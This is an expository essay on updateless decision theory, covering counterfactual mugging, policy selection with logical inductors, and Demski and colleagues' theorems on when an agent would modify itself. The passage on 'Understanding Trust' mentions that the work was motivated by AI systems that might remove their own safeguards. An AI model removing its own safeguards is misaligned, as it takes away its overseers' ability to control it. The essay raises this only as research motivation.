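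Suppose Omega shows the agent its source code, and the agent runs a long calculation to estimate Omega's accuracy as a whole percentage. Paying is better if the accuracy is above 50.5%, so the agent should pay if the estimate is 51 or more. It could plan for this by writing a separate tails row for each estimate from 0 to 100, which makes 101 rows and about 2.5 × 10^30 policies. To compare them, the agent needs to know how likely each estimate is, and how paying at an estimate of 60 affects what Omega does when the estimate is 40. It has to calculate these numbers too, and the table has no rows for them. The agent could add those rows, but choosing between the larger tables would take still more calculation, so whichever table it picks, it relies on numbers that have no rows in that table.

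Putting all of this in the prior would not solve the problem, because a prior detailed enough to cover it would itself take long calculations to use, and the agent would not have planned for their results either. The prior would also have to contain a great deal of information. With ten yes-or-no observations, an environment could assign a separate payoff to each of the 1.8 × 10^308 policies. It could even reward exactly one policy and punish any deviation from it, and an agent that hasn't been told which policy that is can only guess. UDT1.1's formula avoids this difficulty by assuming that the agent starts out with all these payoffs. A practical algorithm needs an environment with enough structure for the agent to learn.

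UDT1.01 keeps a list of planned observations, but pairs each one with a procedure to run on whatever the agent has worked out by then. The agent estimates how a small increase in its chance of taking each action would affect its overall prospects, including those in situations it isn't in, and takes the action with the best estimate. Suppose Omega's payment on heads is proportional to the agent's chance of paying on tails. Raising that chance by one percentage point adds an expected 0.5 × $100 = $50 on heads and costs an expected 0.5 × $1 = $0.50 on tails, so the agent pays. If its calculations had shown that Omega ignores what it would do, the same increase would have cost $0.50 and gained nothing, so the agent would have refused.

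The proposal comes with a proof that, whatever mixture of algorithms an agent uses for a planned observation, adding a little UDT1.01 is at least as good as adding the same amount of any other algorithm. The proof needs strong assumptions, however, and covers only small changes. An agent that improves by small steps may miss a better policy that requires changing several rows together, as in Dai's game with two copies.

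In Ginsberg's terms, UDT1.01's tails row contains something like "think about your situation and decide what to do" instead of a primitive action. An observer who watched the agent finish could still write "on tails, pay" in an ordinary table. But the agent didn't have that table before it did the thinking, so it can't have decided by looking up the answer.

### Choosing a policy after a little thought

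The same problem is worse for mathematical facts, because an agent can learn them just by thinking. Researchers often model this kind of learning with a logical inductor, a procedure that assigns probabilities to mathematical claims and improves them as it runs. It works like a market in which simple programs trade claims, and the price of a claim is its probability.

*Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* describes what goes wrong if an agent acts on the inductor's latest beliefs. The agent can take $5 or $10, and it knows whether a hidden bit is 0 or 1. A powerful predictor considers both values equally likely. If the bit is 1, the agent gets a large reward (say $100) as long as the predictor expects that it would have taken the $5 if the bit had been 0. An agent that takes $5 on 0 and $10 on 1 averages 0.5 × $5 + 0.5 × $110 = $57.50. But when the bit is 0, the prediction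 doesn't affect the agent's payoff, and when it is 1, the agent can no longer control what it would have done on 0. So it learns to take $10 every time. An updateless agent would go back to its prior and choose a policy, but a logical inductor has no suitable prior to go back to, because its beliefs don't come from conditioning a fixed one.

Abram Demski (2017), in *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, proposed using the inductor's own early beliefs instead. If the agent has time *n* to make its decision, it does the following:

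1. It runs the inductor for a much shorter time, *f(n)*. One option is the logarithm of *n*, which to base 2 gives about 20 steps out of a million.
2. It considers a list of programs, each of which would take the inductor's later beliefs as input and return an action. It estimates the expected utility of adopting each program by its early beliefs, and picks the best. (Now and then it picks one at random, so that it can learn about programs it would otherwise never try.)
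3. It runs the inductor for the full time *n*.
4. It gives the later beliefs to the program it picked, and does what the program returns.

Each program is a policy that takes a whole set of beliefs as input. A table would need a row for every set of beliefs the inductor might reach, but a program can be very short. For example, one program on the list might return whichever action has the highest expected utility according to the later beliefs. This is the policy of updating, and the agent will adopt it whenever its early beliefs favor it.

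Dai's original proposal left open what a UDT agent should do if Omega uses a digit of pi instead of a coin. Under policy selection, the answer depends on whether the short run can work out the digit. If it can't, the agent's early beliefs about the digit are much like those about a coin toss, so the agent picks a program that pays, and it still pays after the long run has shown that it loses on that digit. If the short run can work out the digit, the agent already knows when it picks a program that it will lose, so it picks one that refuses to pay.

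The method also helps in a version of Newcomb's Problem where the agent has more computing power than the predictor. The agent can work out exactly what the predictor has done, and is then tempted to take both boxes. But if the agent picks its program early enough, the predictor has time to work out which one, so the agent does best with a program that takes only the closed box. *Two Types of Updatelessness* separates this case from the counterfactual mugging because here the gain goes to the agent that chooses. In the mugging, the gain goes to a possible self that the agent no longer believes in, so whether paying was worthwhile depends on the prior.

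Demski called policy selection a "dirty trick" and thought there was at least one problem it couldn't solve. In that problem, an agent gets 5 for staying off a bridge and 10 for crossing it, but if the agent crosses because of one of its random picks, a troll blows up the bridge and the agent gets 0. Demski sketched a proof that the agent would eventually convince itself that crossing is always bad, however slowly *f* grows. Paul Christiano doubted the argument in the comments, and Demski agreed that it needed a more careful check.

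This agent is updateless about what it learns after time *f(n)*, but it has no finished table at that point, because the program it picked may still have a lot of computing to do. The critic can fairly say that the agent is locked into its program. Demski raised this too, and wanted an agent that could keep thinking about which policy to use. But unlike a list of answers, a program can calculate an answer that nobody had worked out when the agent picked the program.

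### How much should an agent ignore?

Policy selection works only if the short run has the right length. An agent that stops too early has poor beliefs and may pick a terrible program, while one that stops too late already knows what it should have ignored. *Two Types of Updatelessness* illustrates this with an Omega that bets on whether a large number is prime, where the problem is how many shortcuts for testing primes the agent should use before it decides.

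We can put numbers on this. Suppose Omega picks a number near 10^100. If it is composite, Omega asks for $100, and if it is prime, Omega gives $10,000 to an agent that would have paid. About one number in 230 of that size is prime. Numbers that end in 1, 3, 7 or 9 are more likely to be prime, and so are numbers that don't divide by 3. The agent values the policy of paying differently depending on how far it has got:

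| What the agent has worked out | Chance of a prime | Value of paying |
|---|---|---|
| Only the size of the number | 1 in 230 | −$56 |
| It ends in 1, 3, 7 or 9 | 1 in 92 | +$10 |
| It also doesn't divide by 3 | 1 in 61 | +$64 |
| It is composite | 0 | −$100 |

The agent refuses if it stops at the first row, pays if it stops at either of the next two, and refuses if it finishes the test. Under UDT the agent should use its prior, but each of these rows could arguably count as the prior, and UDT doesn't specify which one to use.

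Going back as far as possible doesn't work, because very early beliefs can be absurd. In the discussion of that post, one participant imagined an Omega that asks for $1 and says it would have paid $100 if the second prime number had been 4. An agent that knows too little arithmetic to rule this out might pay. Another participant pointed out that an agent too weak to settle a mathematical question is usually too weak to prove that the question is hard, so it can't be sure that its early beliefs don't already contain the answer. The reply was that the agent could make a good guess from experience with similar questions.

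Richard Ngo later suggested adding another layer, in which still earlier beliefs decide how to use the early ones. Martín Soto, who has worked with Demski on the problem, replied in the same comments on Demski's post that extra layers protect more against learning too much but let a more ignorant agent make the first choice. Soto thinks no general solution exists, because an agent could be sure of ignoring exactly the right information only if it had already thought hard about all of it or happened to start with the right prior.

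Learning too little is especially risky when several agents are involved. Suppose two drivers are heading towards each other, and each wants the other to swerve. A driver who waits to see what the other does, and swerves if necessary, will lose to anyone who knows this. So each driver has a reason to commit to driving straight before learning anything about the other, or even thinking much about them. If both do this, they crash. A driver who updates gives up some bargaining power but avoids the crash.

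Agents between the two extremes ignore some facts and update on others. An agent that might learn three facts has eight possible commitments, from ignoring none to ignoring all three. These don't form a single scale, because an agent that ignores only the first fact is neither more nor less updateless than one that ignores only the second. A real agent could learn endlessly many facts, including some it has never thought of, so it can't make a complete table of which ones to ignore. It has to commit to a rule that sorts them, without knowing how the rule will sort every fact.

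One LessWrong commenter describes an updateless decision as one made by an agent that knows less. In UDT as Dai proposed it, the agent at its most ignorant picks a policy once and for all. The commenter agrees with the critic that the policy "is no longer making decisions" after that. But an agent that knows too little can't work out a good policy, or even write one down, so in practice it has to forget less. It must then choose how much to forget, and therefore which more ignorant version of itself to follow. It makes this choice before looking at what that version would tell it to do, since otherwise it would just pick the advice it liked.

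On this view, someone who learned on Tuesday that Omega's coin rarely lands heads has to decide whether to follow their Monday self, who would pay, or their Tuesday self, who wouldn't. A critic could call either self's policy a table, but neither table contains the decision about which self to follow.

### Would an updateless agent fill in its rows early?

An agent that leaves rows blank relies on its later self to fill them in well. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) asked when an agent would want to interfere with its later decisions. They were interested in AI systems that might remove their own safeguards, but their formal model is useful here because it represents self-modification as forcing particular rows of the agent's policy to contain particular actions. Their theorems therefore show when an updateless agent would rather write a row now than work it out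 later.

The simplest theorem is for UDT1.1. The theorem assumes that the world is fair, meaning that an agent's prospects depend on its outward behavior and not on how it produces that behavior. For any policy in which the agent modifies itself, there is another with the same outward behavior and no modification. For example, instead of rewiring itself, a robot can pretend to do so and then act as the rewired robot would. The two policies are equally good, so UDT1.1 never strictly prefers to modify itself.

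Demski and colleagues didn't find this very satisfying. UDT1.1 chooses every row in one calculation, so it has no later decisions to trust. They think powerful agents can't operate this way and will have to do new reasoning when they face a new situation. They want theorems in which an agent trusts its later self without being able to predict what that self will do.

UDT1 is a better candidate because it considers one row at a time. But two copies can both choose a lower-paying option because each expects the other to choose it. An agent that foresaw this would want to set both rows to the better option.

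The most informative theorem about UDT1 rules out such traps with assumptions about what the agent believes. In outline:

- A modification forces only one row, and can't set off further modifications.
- Forcing a row is worth exactly as much as if the agent would have chosen that action anyway.
- The agent knows that it follows UDT1's rule, though it needn't know which actions the rule will produce.
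- It is certain that choosing the later action separately gives the same result as choosing it together with the present one.
- It expects the later action picked by such a joint comparison, whatever it turns out to be, to do at least as well as the best action it could name now.

Under these assumptions, UDT1 never strictly prefers to fill in a row early, so the agent can leave the row blank even though it doesn't know what the row will eventually contain. This is the clearest answer yet to the claim that an updateless agent needs its whole table before it acts.

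Demski and colleagues call their results mathematical sketches and consider the last assumption very strong. They compare it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what the move is. The agent has to know what its blank rows are worth, even if it doesn't know their contents. The theorems also don't show that the agent would object to having a table. An agent that never strictly prefers to write a row early may still be indifferent between writing it early and waiting, and would then accept a finished table with the right rows.

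### Updating where it does no harm

These theorems take the agent's prior as given, so they don't cover how it should handle what it learns by calculating. Demski and colleagues hope to treat calculation the way UDT already treats ordinary evidence. They explain the idea with a variation on the mugging. Omega's coin has an unknown bias, with every bias equally likely. Omega tosses it a few times for you before the toss that counts. If that toss lands heads, Omega asks you for $10. If it lands tails, Omega may give you $100, depending on what you would have done on heads.

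Suppose all ten practice tosses land heads, which makes the chance of heads on the next toss 11/12. If Omega considers only what you would do after seeing those ten heads, paying is worth (1/12) × $100 − (11/12) × $10, or about −$0.83, and UDT refuses. If Omega instead considers what you would do after every possible run of practice tosses, and pays you with a probability equal to your overall chance of paying, your answer after ten heads also affects your reward after other runs, and UDT pays however the practice tosses land. So UDT takes the practice tosses into account, as an updating agent would, only when Omega does. More generally, UDT acts as if it had updated whenever its choice has almost no effect on how likely the other cases are or how well it does in them.

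An agent that treated its calculations this way could learn as much mathematics as it liked and hold back only where that mattered. Nobody has shown how to build one. The inductor's earliest beliefs are more or less arbitrary, and it isn't clear what should count as an observation when the agent is only thinking. If an observation is the agent's full set of beliefs, the problem of the 101 estimates comes back in another form. At any time, the inductor has probabilities for only finitely many statements, and a statement listing all those probabilities would be longer than any of those statements. The agent therefore has no probability for the observation it is supposed to plan for. Demski and colleagues describe an unpublished construction by Sam Eisenstat that deals with the length of these statements, but they only conjecture that it will lead to a good version of UDT. Demski's earlier attempt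 with Soto produced a version that they don't consider very good.

Researchers are also exploring weaker forms of updatelessness. *Open-Minded Updatelessness*, a LessWrong topic page that Demski edited in May 2026, describes a family of proposals that let an agent change some of its probabilities without fully updating on its evidence. Demski's own research has moved toward agents that do update. According to *Abram Demski*, a profile from the research mentoring program MATS, he now models trust between such agents and studies when one logical inductor should trust another.

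### Testing a procedure from outside

If full updatelessness is this hard to achieve, we need a reason not to just update. Defenders of UDT often give a version of Newcomb's Problem in which both boxes are transparent. The small box contains some money. Omega, who predicts very well, fills the large box for people who would leave the small one behind even if they saw that the large one was empty. An updating agent who sees the large box empty takes the small one, since there is nothing else to take, while an updateless agent would leave it and so almost always finds the large box full.

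Some philosophers think there is no real disagreement here, because updating theories are about which act is best and UDT is about which policy is best. A recent argument for UDT disputes this. It holds that a decision problem should let us plug in any decision procedure and calculate what happens. The procedure takes a description of a situation and returns an action. We may need to run it several times, because Omega's prediction also depends on what the procedure would do. We then compare how much different procedures earn on average, and the updateless procedure earns the most.

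The comparison is fair only if the procedure receives accurate descriptions of its situations, and the result depends on what counts as accurate. The comparison favors UDT if Omega may ask what you would do on seeing an empty box that never exists. But we could require your beliefs to be correct whenever you are asked to choose, including your beliefs about whether you are only part of Omega's prediction. An updating agent then often has enough information to make the better choice, because it knows that its answer might decide whether the large box is full. UDT also has the disadvantage that somebody must supply a prior in addition to the agent's present beliefs, which are all that updating theories need.

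However, the argument has no bearing on lookup tables, because payoffs in the decision problem depend on the procedure's answers, not its code. A finished table of the same answers would earn exactly as much.
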